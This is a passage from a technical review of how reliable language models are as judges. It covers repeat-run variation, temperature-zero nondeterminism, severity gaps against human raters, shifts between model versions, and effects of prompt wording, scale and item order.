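The two studies count disagreement differently. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs outside the majority, while Ayyagari's is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge picks answer A in nine runs out of ten, Yagubyan's rate is 10% and Ayyagari's is 20%. The 13.6% and the 4.9% are therefore not on the same scale, and the studies also used different temperatures.

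Yagubyan also estimated how many runs a stable verdict needs. The method was to draw a smaller number of runs at random from the 50, take the majority, and check whether it matched the majority of all 50:

| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 most stable | 1 | 3 |
| The 15 least stable | 15 | more than 50 |

The figure of 11 is an average over questions that need very different numbers of runs. If a judge picks answer A 90% of the time, a majority of three runs will favor A 97% of the time. If it picks A only 60% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will favor A just 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs. If the judge is evenly split, more runs won't produce a reliable winner, and a tie is the most accurate result.

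A match with the 50-run majority also doesn't show whether the verdict is right. The study had no correct answers to compare verdicts with, although Yagubyan calls the mismatches "incorrect outcomes". A judge that consistently preferred the worse answer would match its majority in a single run and still be wrong.

### Does switching off sampling make a judge worse?

Setting the temperature to zero is the obvious way to reduce variation between repeated scores, but Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it has a drawback, because all three of their judges had lower balanced accuracy on SummaC without sampling. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of consistent summaries and the percentage of inconsistent summaries that the judge labeled correctly.

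| Judge | One run with sampling (average ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The table gives little evidence that switching off sampling makes a judge worse. Qwen 3 lost 0.2 points compared with a single sampled run and 1.4 points compared with the majority of three. For every judge, the loss compared with a single run was no bigger than the normal variation between runs. All three differences go in the same direction, so there may be a small real loss, but most of the gap with the majority vote comes from voting itself. Voting can cancel out some of a judge's errors only if its answers vary between runs, and it triples the price.

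### How much noise is left at temperature zero?

In 2024, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty measured the effect of temperature on reliability with a coefficient called McDonald's omega. According to Ayyagari, they found that judges became less reliable as the temperature rose. The newer studies show how much scores still vary at the lowest temperatures.

In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at 0, GPT-4.1-mini departed from its usual verdict half the time on one question. In Sunkavalli's audit, lowering the temperature from its normal 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge.

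Ayyagari ran the largest of these tests, with ten runs of every item at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. The candidates' answers and their order were the same in every run. The table gives the share of pairs of runs that disagreed. For MT-Bench, where the judge scored each answer separately, two runs disagree if they differ on which of two models scored higher or on whether the models tied.

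| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

Haiku 4.5 was about 40 times as stable as Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet is the larger and more expensive model. But Ayyagari did not stop the platform from reusing stored answers to repeated requests. If the platform reused answers more often for Haiku, that would explain some of Haiku's consistency. Reuse may also mean that the true rates of variation for all four judges are higher than the table shows. Gemini's figures come from an unusual setup, with the smallest reasoning budget the model accepts.

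The newest judges in these studies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so the exact rates may not apply to models released in late 2026. The temperature-zero results are also of little practical use for a judge such as GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept a custom temperature.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Thinking Machines traced varying output at temperature zero to rounding that depends on how many requests a server handles together. Ayyagari lists two other possible causes. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's subnetworks. If a batch contains too many tokens for one subnetwork, the software may have to send some elsewhere, so other customers' requests can affect the result. Providers also spread requests over different generations of chips, which may round differently.

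Ayyagari could see only the finished verdicts, so the study cannot show how much each of the three causes contributes. All of them depend on the provider's equipment and on other customers' traffic, which the person using the judge can't see or control.

A tiny difference in the logits changes the output only where two tokens are nearly tied, and a judge that reasons at length produces more near ties. Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. Sunkavalli's judges wrote only a short list of scores, with a limit of 100 tokens, and the cheaper ones reached a dependability of 0.90 to 1.00 at temperature zero. Short answers may partly explain this consistency, but the two studies also used different models, platforms and tasks.

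### Consistent judges that disagree with people

High self-agreement does not mean that a model's scores are good. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two small models run locally, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
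| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the poor match with their scores, since their average pairwise correlation was 0.967. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the result may not hold for better writing. The paper also doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low setting would make near-perfect repeatability unsurprising.

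Sunkavalli, who fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, found the same problem in an audit of larger models. Compared with the human scores, the judges' average severity on the Brazilian essays ranged from 30 points too lenient (Llama 3.3) to 189 points too severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6). This 219-point spread is about five times the standard deviation of the repeat noise. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved a judge's average score by no more than 9 points. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the noise but leaves the severity nearly unchanged.

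Anyone choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores would miss the 219-point spread between judges, since all twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they come from websites where students submit practice essays, but the spread does not depend on them.

English essays allowed a better comparison with people, because two trained raters had scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and the most severe model was 15% to 33%. Part of that difference arises because eleven models will include more extreme scorers than two people. After Sunkavalli allowed for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

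The audit also tested whether any judge came as close to a human score as the two trained raters came to each other. The best judge did so on only one of the four sets of English essays, even with three runs averaged.

### New versions of the same judge

A new version of a model can change scores far more than repeat noise does. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays:

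| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To test whether these differences were due to chance, Sunkavalli repeatedly swapped the two versions' scores at random, essay by essay, and recorded how large a shift this could produce. All five real shifts were beyond the 99% limit. The 19-point change between Opus versions is smaller than the typical noise in a single score, but it was still detectable because noise mostly cancels out over 977 essays.

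The shifts in severity have no common direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next, so a school could not predict the effect of one upgrade from the effect of the last. Agreement with the human scores also changed measurably in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had expected agreement to stay the same while severity changed, which would have made the change hard to notice.

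Every model in the audit ran on Amazon's cloud platform, so some of each shift could come from the serving software instead of the model. Ayyagari's study provides independent support for the largest Claude shift. It used Google's platform and chatbot answers instead of essays, and Sonnet 4.6 again scored lower than Sonnet 4.5, averaging 7.64 out of 10 against 8.33.

Researchers cannot always keep using an old model version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the English ones.

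### Small changes to the wording or the scale

In practice, people edit their prompts, so the input is not always identical. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested how much trivial edits affect scores. They gave seven models each scoring prompt in four forms: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

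Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a test from the ability of the people taking it. Here it separates the effect of the prompt from the quality of the item. The model gives the probability that an item of quality θ gets a score of k or higher:

$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

The threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a score below k as a score of k or higher. The discrimination α is how sharply the probability of a score of k or higher rises around that point. Each of the four forms of the prompt has its own thresholds and discrimination, but an item's quality is the same under all of them.

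The researchers then applied two tests. The first was whether items with the same score varied in estimated quality by a similar amount under all four prompts, with a relative difference of at most 10%. The second was whether at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflected real differences between items instead of uncertainty in the estimates. For text, only 15 of the 98 combinations of judge and criterion passed both tests, and for images none did. Stability on one criterion also did not predict stability on another. GPT-4o-mini's relative difference was 4% when it scored the relevance of summaries and 92% when it scored their factual consistency.

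The researchers did all of this at temperature zero to get deterministic output. Ayyagari's results show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee this, so some of the apparent effect of wording may be noise between repeat runs. This is less of a problem for Yagubyan's test of wording, which used 20 runs per prompt. Two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, though on a close question the majority of 20 runs can still change by chance.

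The number of points on the scale also matters. When Choi and colleagues had judges rate the naturalness of chatbot replies on a three-point scale, between 57% and 87% of the variance in scores reflected real differences, depending on the judge. With a five-point scale, the share rose to between 91% and 95%. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. On tasks with fairly clear answers, such as rating how similar two sentences are, each model's scores were close to proportional across scales, as when a 4 out of 5 becomes an 8 out of 10. The same model's scores agreed much less across scales on MT-Bench and SummEval, where quality is more subjective. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so random variation between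 runs probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

The researchers also had twelve graduate students score 150 of the items on all three scales. The models agreed with the students best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale, although the best scale varied between benchmarks. The number of available scores can't explain the difference, because everyone could use fractions, such as 3.5 out of 5 instead of 7 out of 10. A 7 out of 10 from one study and a 3.5 out of 5 from another may therefore not mean the same thing, even if they come from the same judge.

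## Do earlier verdicts in a conversation change the next one?

When a language model judges several essays in one conversation, its earlier verdicts are part of the context for the next one. Researchers test whether they affect a later verdict by keeping the item fixed and changing what comes before it. The effect is called assimilation if a run of rejections makes another rejection more likely, and contrast if it makes one less likely.

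The experiments leave little doubt that earlier verdicts can change later ones, and most of the evidence points to contrast. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports assimilation from an experiment with 84,000 responses, but several of its numbers suggest contrast.

### Threshold priming

Search engine researchers first saw contrast in human assessors, whom they ask to rate how relevant documents are to a query. Assessors who started with irrelevant documents gave later ones higher ratings than assessors who started with relevant ones did. The effect is called threshold priming because the early documents seem to set the threshold that later ones have to reach.

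Chen, Liu and colleagues tested language models for the same effect in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024). They took documents with a relevance of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 and placed other documents before them in the same prompt. The earlier documents all had a relevance of 0 in one version and 3 in the other. They ran 20 trials for each of ten queries.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 all gave later documents lower scores after highly relevant ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so only with four early documents and four later ones. With four early and eight later, there was no clear difference, and with eight of each, it scored the later documents slightly higher. That last result (p = 0.049) is weak evidence in a study with dozens of comparisons. All four models are now long out of date.

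This design can't separate the effect of reading poor documents from the effect of having given them low scores. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) separated the two using five small open models that judged items in batches of 25. It kept the items the same but replaced the verdicts a model had already written with verdicts from another batch. This changed between 7% and 23% of decisions, so the earlier verdicts themselves affect later ones.

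### One verdict after another

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) measured how each verdict depends on the ones just before it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 research proposals. Every prompt contained all 30 in a random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one by one. All three judges received the same 200 orders and gave 6,000 verdicts each.

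Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9). The set of proposals was always the same and only the order changed, so the gap can't be explained by Gemini comparing each proposal with the rest of the set, which would be a reasonable way to judge.

Some of the gap would appear even if earlier verdicts had no effect. Each of the 30 proposals occurs once per batch, so after the judge accepts one, the other 29 are slightly weaker on average than they would be after a rejection. This can account for at most 3.4 points of the gap. But if the judge is lenient throughout one conversation and harsh throughout another, neighboring verdicts will tend to match, which hides some of the contrast.

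Li and Ding's statistical model deals with both problems by estimating the quality of each proposal and the leniency of each conversation. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of acceptance, 1 means 73%, and −1 means 27%. The model is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta + C)}}$$

$$C = \beta_1 Y_1 + \dots + \beta_K Y_K + \gamma F + u$$

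The terms are as follows:

- θ is the proposal's quality by this judge's standard, and C is the shift that comes from the context.
- Y₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it. Y₂ is the same for the proposal before that, and so on back to Y_K. Each β is the change in log-odds after an acceptance at that distance, so a negative β means contrast and a positive one means assimilation.
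- F is 1 for the first proposal in a conversation and 0 for all the others. It is needed because the first proposal has no earlier verdict, and γ is the size of this first-position effect.
- u is the leniency of the whole conversation. It is the same for all 30 proposals and varies at random between conversations.

For Gemini, only the previous verdict mattered. For the other two judges, the best-fitting model went back three verdicts. The estimates for Gemini and Claude are:

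| Term | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the previous proposal (β₁) | −0.529 | −1.055 |
| Accepted the one two places back (β₂) | not needed | −0.380 |
| Accepted the one three places back (β₃) | not needed | −0.311 |
| First position (γ) | −0.528 | +1.879 |
| Variance between conversations (of u) | 0.446 | 0.418 |

A proposal with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of acceptance in an average conversation after a run of rejections. With Gemini, the chance falls to 62% if the model accepted the previous proposal. With Claude, it falls to 49% after one acceptance and to 32% after three in a row.

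Differences between whole conversations matter about as much. In a conversation one standard deviation harsher than average, Gemini's chance of accepting the same proposal falls from 73% to 58%. GPT-5.4-mini had a much larger variance between conversations, 1.173, so a one-standard-deviation difference would lower a 73% chance to 48%.

To check the model, Li and Ding collected another 100 batches and predicted how often each judge would move from one verdict to another, such as from a rejection to an acceptance. They made 36 predictions, covering pairs of verdicts up to three places apart, and 34 of the observed rates fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The model therefore describes these judges well on these 30 proposals. It covers only yes-or-no verdicts, and how far the pattern extends to other tasks is unknown.

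### Histories of five to fifty verdicts

Temkit studied longer histories, with 63 items in three domains. Twelve models judged whether pieces of code were ready for production, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each domain had seven clearly good items, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

The models judged each item in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers about other items. The earlier answers were about 90% "no", about 90% "yes", or evenly split. Temkit wrote these histories in advance with correct verdicts, so a mostly "no" history also contained mostly bad items. Each model answered ten times in each condition, at a temperature of 1.

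The majority verdict after a conversation history differed from the majority verdict in a fresh context in 15.3% of cases, where a case is one model judging one item after one kind and length of history. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the majority of ten runs can vary on a close question.

However, noise can't explain most of the flips. The model's answers in a fresh context were unanimous in about 88% of cases, and chance would almost never reverse a majority like that. Even if half of the remaining cases flipped by chance, they would contribute only about 6 of the 15.3 percentage points.

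The histories had more effect on items where a model's ten fresh answers were more evenly split, which was Temkit's measure of uncertainty. Ignoring the sign, Cohen's d (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) was 0.17 overall and 0.36 for the most uncertain items. Temkit also found a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the change, but this is partly an artifact, because ten answers to a close question vary more by chance than ten answers to an easy one.

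Five earlier verdicts changed the answers about as much as fifty did, with a fitted change of only 0.2 percentage points across the extra 45 turns. Temkit tested nothing between zero and five turns, so one or two verdicts might be enough to produce the same effect.

Temkit also placed five "no" verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history that was otherwise balanced. Placement made no detectable difference, and Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough. But in the main experiment, a balanced history changed the answers nearly as much as a mostly "no" one. The placement test had no fully balanced 50-turn history for comparison, so the five "no" verdicts may have added very little.

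### Did the answers move toward the history or away from it?

Temkit's measure is a bias score:

bias score = share of target answers after the history − share of target answers in a fresh context

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after a mostly "no" or balanced history. After a mostly "no" history, a positive score should therefore mean more "no" answers and a negative score fewer.

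The average score after mostly "no" histories was −0.113. By the formula, "no" became 11.3 percentage points less common, but Temkit describes the result as a shift toward "no". The paper's first version, which had eleven models and a score of −0.107, gives averages for all three kinds of history. The two interpretations look like this:

| History | Bias score | Change according to the formula | Change as Temkit describes it |
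|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.107 | 10.7 points more "yes" | 10.7 points more "no" |
| Balanced | −0.097 | 9.7 points more "yes" | 9.7 points more "no" |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.049 | 4.9 points more "yes" | 4.9 points more "yes" |

If the formula is right, models answered "yes" 5.8 points more often after mostly "no" histories than after mostly "yes" ones, a contrast effect. If Temkit's description is right, they answered "yes" 15.6 points less often after mostly "no" histories, an assimilation effect.

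Five examples in an appendix suggest that the software did not always count the change in "yes" answers regardless of the history. If it had, the description would be correct and the formula wrong. GPT-4.1 Nano called these five comments inappropriate in all ten fresh runs and appropriate in all ten runs after a mostly "no" history. Their bias score is −1.00, but counting "yes" answers would give +1.00. According to Temkit's own note on these examples, the model moved away from the history.

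Temkit also measured GPT-4.1 Nano's token probabilities on the code questions. The average probability of "yes" was 0.13 in a fresh context, and it rose after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. In another test, the same model judged the same code at lower temperatures, and its bias score after mostly "no" histories was −0.281 at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. This score almost certainly reflects a rise in "yes" answers, because an average probability of 0.13 can't fall by 0.281, and lowering the temperature could not raise the starting value enough to allow that.

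The main text supports the opposite reading, as does a chart caption that labels negative scores as "more 'no'". An early summary on the project's GitHub page, chutapp's *AMEL*, also lists "Assimilation, not contrast" among the findings. The formula, the examples and the token probabilities make a shift toward "yes" more likely, but they don't resolve the conflict. Counting the "no" answers in the project's dataset would settle the question, since each record includes the kind of history and the model's verdict.

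A shift toward "yes" would also explain another of Temkit's results more simply. The average score was +0.051 when the history matched the item's correct answer, as with a clearly bad meal after mostly "no" verdicts, and −0.110 when it did not. Temkit treats these as two effects, assimilation for matching items and resistance for the others. But clearly bad items barely moved after any history. If every history made "yes" more common on the other items, that shift alone would make the average positive for matching items and negative for the rest. "Resistance" also doesn't fit a score of −0.110, because a model that resisted the history and kept its original answers would score 0.

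Whether an effect counts as assimilation or contrast can depend on what the scores are compared with. Suppose any history makes a judge more lenient. Compared with a fresh context, this looks like contrast after harsh verdicts and like assimilation after generous ones, even though the content of the verdicts made no difference. Comparing a harsh history with a generous one of the same length avoids this problem, because the added leniency affects both.

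### Temkit's items and missing answers

Temkit wrote all 63 items. A week later, Temkit sorted them again without looking at the original labels and gave 60 the same label. Five paid annotators later rated the items too. But the label "ambiguous" often didn't match the models' answers. In 79% of the cases involving items with that label, the model gave the same answer every time it was asked in a fresh context. The results for uncertain items are more trustworthy because they use the models' own answers instead of these labels.

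Missing answers are a bigger problem. The software could not extract a "yes" or "no" from 7.1% of responses, and the rate was higher in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after mostly "no" histories (6.3%). The rate reached 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Qwen3 30B, which often gave conditional answers such as "This depends on...". Depending on how Temkit filled in the missing answers, the overall d could be anywhere from −0.025 to −0.32. The extremes are unlikely, but the range includes effects close to zero.

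The way the software parsed the answers also affected the result. The first version checked for "no" before "yes", so it tended to count mixed answers as "no". When Temkit corrected this, 1,643 responses changed from "no" to "yes", and the overall d went from −0.14 to −0.17.

### When the judge creates its own history

In a separate experiment, Temkit had three small models judge all 21 items from a domain in one conversation, so each model saw its own earlier verdicts. In one version, the clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. In the other, items that deserved a "yes" alternated with items that deserved a "no".

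In the sorted version, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% two-thirds of the way through. A judge with no memory would show the same rise, because the bad items come last. Temkit's first version of the paper attributes the rise to earlier verdicts reinforcing later ones, but the later version acknowledges that the item order would also produce it.

The comparison with fresh contexts is more informative, and it gives little support to Temkit's advice to balance the order. The average bias score was −0.015 for the sorted order, which is not distinguishable from zero, and −0.116 for the balanced order. Alternating good and bad items therefore did not bring the verdicts closer to those from fresh contexts. But shifts in opposite directions could cancel out to give an average near zero, so the sorted order may also affect the verdicts.

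### Are fresh contexts stricter?

If Temkit's formula is right, models answered "yes" less often in fresh contexts than after any kind of history. A school that used fresh contexts would then get a stricter judge. Li and Ding's first-position effect seems to be a second test of this idea, since no verdicts come before the first proposal.

Gemini was slightly stricter with the first proposal. For six equally good proposals, Li and Ding's fitted model puts Gemini's chance of acceptance at 66% in first place and about 69% in every later place. Being first had almost the same effect on a proposal as following an accepted one.

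Claude's chance of accepting the first of the six was 91%, but its chance of accepting the second was 42%, because the second nearly always followed an acceptance. From the third onward, the chance settled at a little over 50%.

The two studies therefore do not show that fresh contexts are stricter in general. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Temkit's average scores for the two models have the same sign, but Li and Ding's first-position effects have opposite signs, so the studies probably agree about only one of the models. The comparison is also imperfect because a judge giving its first verdict already has all 30 proposals in its input, whereas a fresh context contains only one.

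### Why averaging over shuffled orders can mislead

A common way to deal with order effects is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. Li and Ding show that this works for finding the best item but can fail when comparing two groups of items.

After enough shuffles, every proposal has appeared early and late, and after acceptances and rejections. Context effects then raise or lower all the acceptance rates similarly, so a better proposal still ends up with a higher rate. The conditions are not exactly the same for every proposal, because no proposal can follow itself, but this difference shrinks as the batch grows. Li and Ding prove that averaging identifies the best proposal as the number of batches increases, provided its lead over the second best is large enough to outweigh that difference.

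Groups are harder to compare because acceptance rates do not rise in a straight line with log-odds. Suppose that each of two groups contains two proposals, and that earlier verdicts have no effect at all:

| Group | Qualities in log-odds | Chances of acceptance | Average quality | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 73% and 73% | 1 | 73% |
| B | −1 and 3 | 27% and 95% | 1 | 61% |

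Group B's proposals are two units above and two units below the average. The stronger one's acceptance rate can't rise much above 95%, but the weaker one's falls by 46 percentage points. The averages in the last column therefore make group A look better, although both groups have the same average quality.

For small differences in spread, Li and Ding give an approximation of what averaging measures:

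$$\Delta \approx \pi'(\mu)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi''(\mu)\,(s_A^2 - s_B^2)$$

Here Δ is the difference between the groups' average acceptance rates, and δ is the difference in their average quality. π(θ) is the acceptance rate of a proposal of quality θ, averaged over contexts. Its slope π′ and curvature π″ are evaluated at μ, the midpoint between the two groups' average qualities, and s² is the variance of quality within each group. In the example δ is 0, so only the second part remains. It equals 0.18, while the true difference is 0.12. The gap arises because the approximation is rough for a spread this large.

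Using fresh contexts would not solve this problem, since it occurs in the example even though earlier verdicts have no influence. Collecting more verdicts makes it worse. In one simulation, Li and Ding gave two groups of 15 items the same average quality but very different spreads. A test based on average acceptance rates should have found a difference only 5% of the time. It found one 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150, because more data reduced the margin of error but not the difference in acceptance rates caused by the spreads. The rate for a standard test based on their statistical model stayed between 3.8% and 5.5%.

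Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. A funder estimating how many proposals will pass should use the acceptance rates, and for that purpose 73% is better than 61%. Someone who cares about acceptance may reasonably reject average log-odds, which treat a rise from 3 to 5 as equal to a rise from 0 to 2. The first raises the chance of acceptance from 95% to 99%, while the second raises it from 50% to 88%.

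Li and Ding also tried both methods on real data. Two statistical techniques had each produced a list of pairs of related terms from statistics papers, and the three judges decided whether each pair was meaningful. An earlier human evaluation had favored a technique called GNC-lasso. The table shows what each method concluded from 160 shuffled batches:

| Judge | Average acceptance rates | Statistical model |
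|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Favored GNC-lasso | Favored GNC-lasso |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Favored GNC-lasso |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favored the other technique | No clear difference |

The statistical model matched the human evaluation more often, but this only weakly supports the model. The human evaluation comes from the 2020 paper that introduced GNC-lasso, and Li co-wrote that paper. Many of the verdicts were also unanimous, including Gemini's on 60% of the pairs. An item that the judge always accepts has no finite log-odds estimate, so Li and Ding had to add an assumption about which values were plausible, and the results partly depend on that assumption.

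### Williams squares

Random shuffling balances the order only on average. With a small number of batches, one proposal may come first more often than the others or repeatedly follow the same strong rival. A Williams square is a set of orders that removes this kind of luck. For four proposals it could look like this:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
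| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each proposal appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. For example, B follows A in the first batch, D in the third and C in the fourth. Such a square exists for any even number of items and needs as many batches as items. Li and Ding randomly assign the proposals to the letters for each new square.

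The benefit of Williams squares over random shuffling is small and depends on the judge. Li and Ding simulated a contest between six items, one of which was slightly better than the rest, and picked the item with the highest acceptance rate. With a judge modeled on Claude and 18 batches, Williams squares found the best item 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.1% for random shuffling. With a judge modeled on Gemini, Williams squares brought no detectable gain, because Gemini's acceptance rate hardly depends on position.

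A Williams square can't correct the problem with comparing groups. In the simulation with equal average qualities and 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher average acceptance rate 98.1% of the time with random shuffling and 98.5% with Williams squares. The square also balances only the immediately preceding item, while Claude's verdicts depended on the last three. With 30 proposals, one complete square takes 30 batches, or 900 verdicts.

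## Does a score depend on the other questions in the prompt?

People often want a judge to answer several questions about the same item. A teacher might ask for separate marks for grammar, structure and argument in one prompt, and a company might have a judge check a chatbot's reply against dozens of rules at once. Each question is then part of the context for the others, so an answer could depend on where its question comes in the list or on which other questions the list contains.

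### Question order in surveys

Survey researchers have long known about this problem. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) called question order "probably the least developed and most problematic aspect of survey research", even after forty years of study.

Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, described a well-known poll from September 1997, in which Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, which retells the experiment, reports that 50% called Clinton trustworthy when his name came first, but 57% did after answering the question about Gore. Gore's rating was higher, at 68% among people who heard his name first, so Clinton's rating moved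 toward Gore's, an effect called assimilation.

Adding a question can change people's answers as much as moving one. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the pollsters first asked whether people approved of President George W. Bush's work, the figure was 88%.

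Neither order gives the "true" figure, so pollsters often vary the order between respondents, as CBS News does with questions about candidates. With a language model judge, researchers can try both orders on the same rater.

### Reversing a list of questions

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine models on 70 social media comments. The models answered ten questions about each comment, with the questions ordered from mild to extreme. The early questions were about whether the comment was negative or disrespectful, and the later ones were about whether it called for violence or mass killing. The models then rated the same comments with the questions in reverse order.

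To compare the two sets of answers, Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, a close relative of the item response model that Choi and colleagues used to test prompt wording. It describes how a rater chooses between two neighboring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". If P(k) is the probability of the more hateful answer and P(k−1) the probability of the one just below it, then

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

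The terms are as follows:

- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to agree. Mass killing has a higher difficulty than disrespect.
- α is the rater's severity.
- τ_k is the extra hurdle for moving up to answer k from the answer below.

Sachdeva and Boudol took θ and δ from human ratings and kept them fixed, so a general shift in a model's answers appears as a change in its severity. Lower scores mean less hatefulness in this study, so a severe judge is less likely to call a comment hateful, although in everyday speech people would probably call that judge lenient.

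Most of the models scored more harshly when the order was reversed, but the change was statistically significant for only four: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. These four ranked lowest of the nine models on a general index of ability.

Among those four, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS). Sachdeva and Boudol describe the larger figure as making GPT-OSS "roughly half as likely" to move up an answer, but that describes the odds, and the probability usually falls by less. If a model was evenly split between two answers in the original order, its chance of choosing the more hateful one would fall from 50% to 35% for GPT-OSS and to 43% for MiniMax.

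The experiment doesn't show why this happened. It could be contrast, where an insult seems minor after a question about mass killing. It could also be assimilation, where a judge that has just answered "strongly disagree" to the extreme questions keeps choosing low answers. Assimilation is a little less likely because the prompt's answer template still listed the questions in their original order, so a model that followed it would have written its answers in that order too. The reversal was also only partial, as the last two questions stayed where they were.

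A single severity figure also does not show differences between questions. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or mass killing. The order may therefore have affected answers to some questions much more than others.

### The order of scoring criteria

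*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested more orders. Six open models scored 96 stories on six criteria, such as coherence and surprise, and 400 news summaries from SummEval on four criteria. Each prompt asked for scores from 1 to 5 on all the criteria at once.

The researchers rotated the list of criteria, so that 1-2-3-4 became 2-3-4-1 and so on, and then did the same with the list backwards. This put every criterion in every position twice. For each judge and criterion, they then tested whether the score depended on the criterion's position. The dependence was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests, when chance alone would produce about three significant results.

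With this many items, even a tiny shift could be significant, so the sizes matter more. The table shows the gap between a criterion's average score in its best position and in its worst, in points on the five-point scale:

| Judge | Stories, average gap | Stories, largest gap | Summaries, average gap | Summaries, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
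| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
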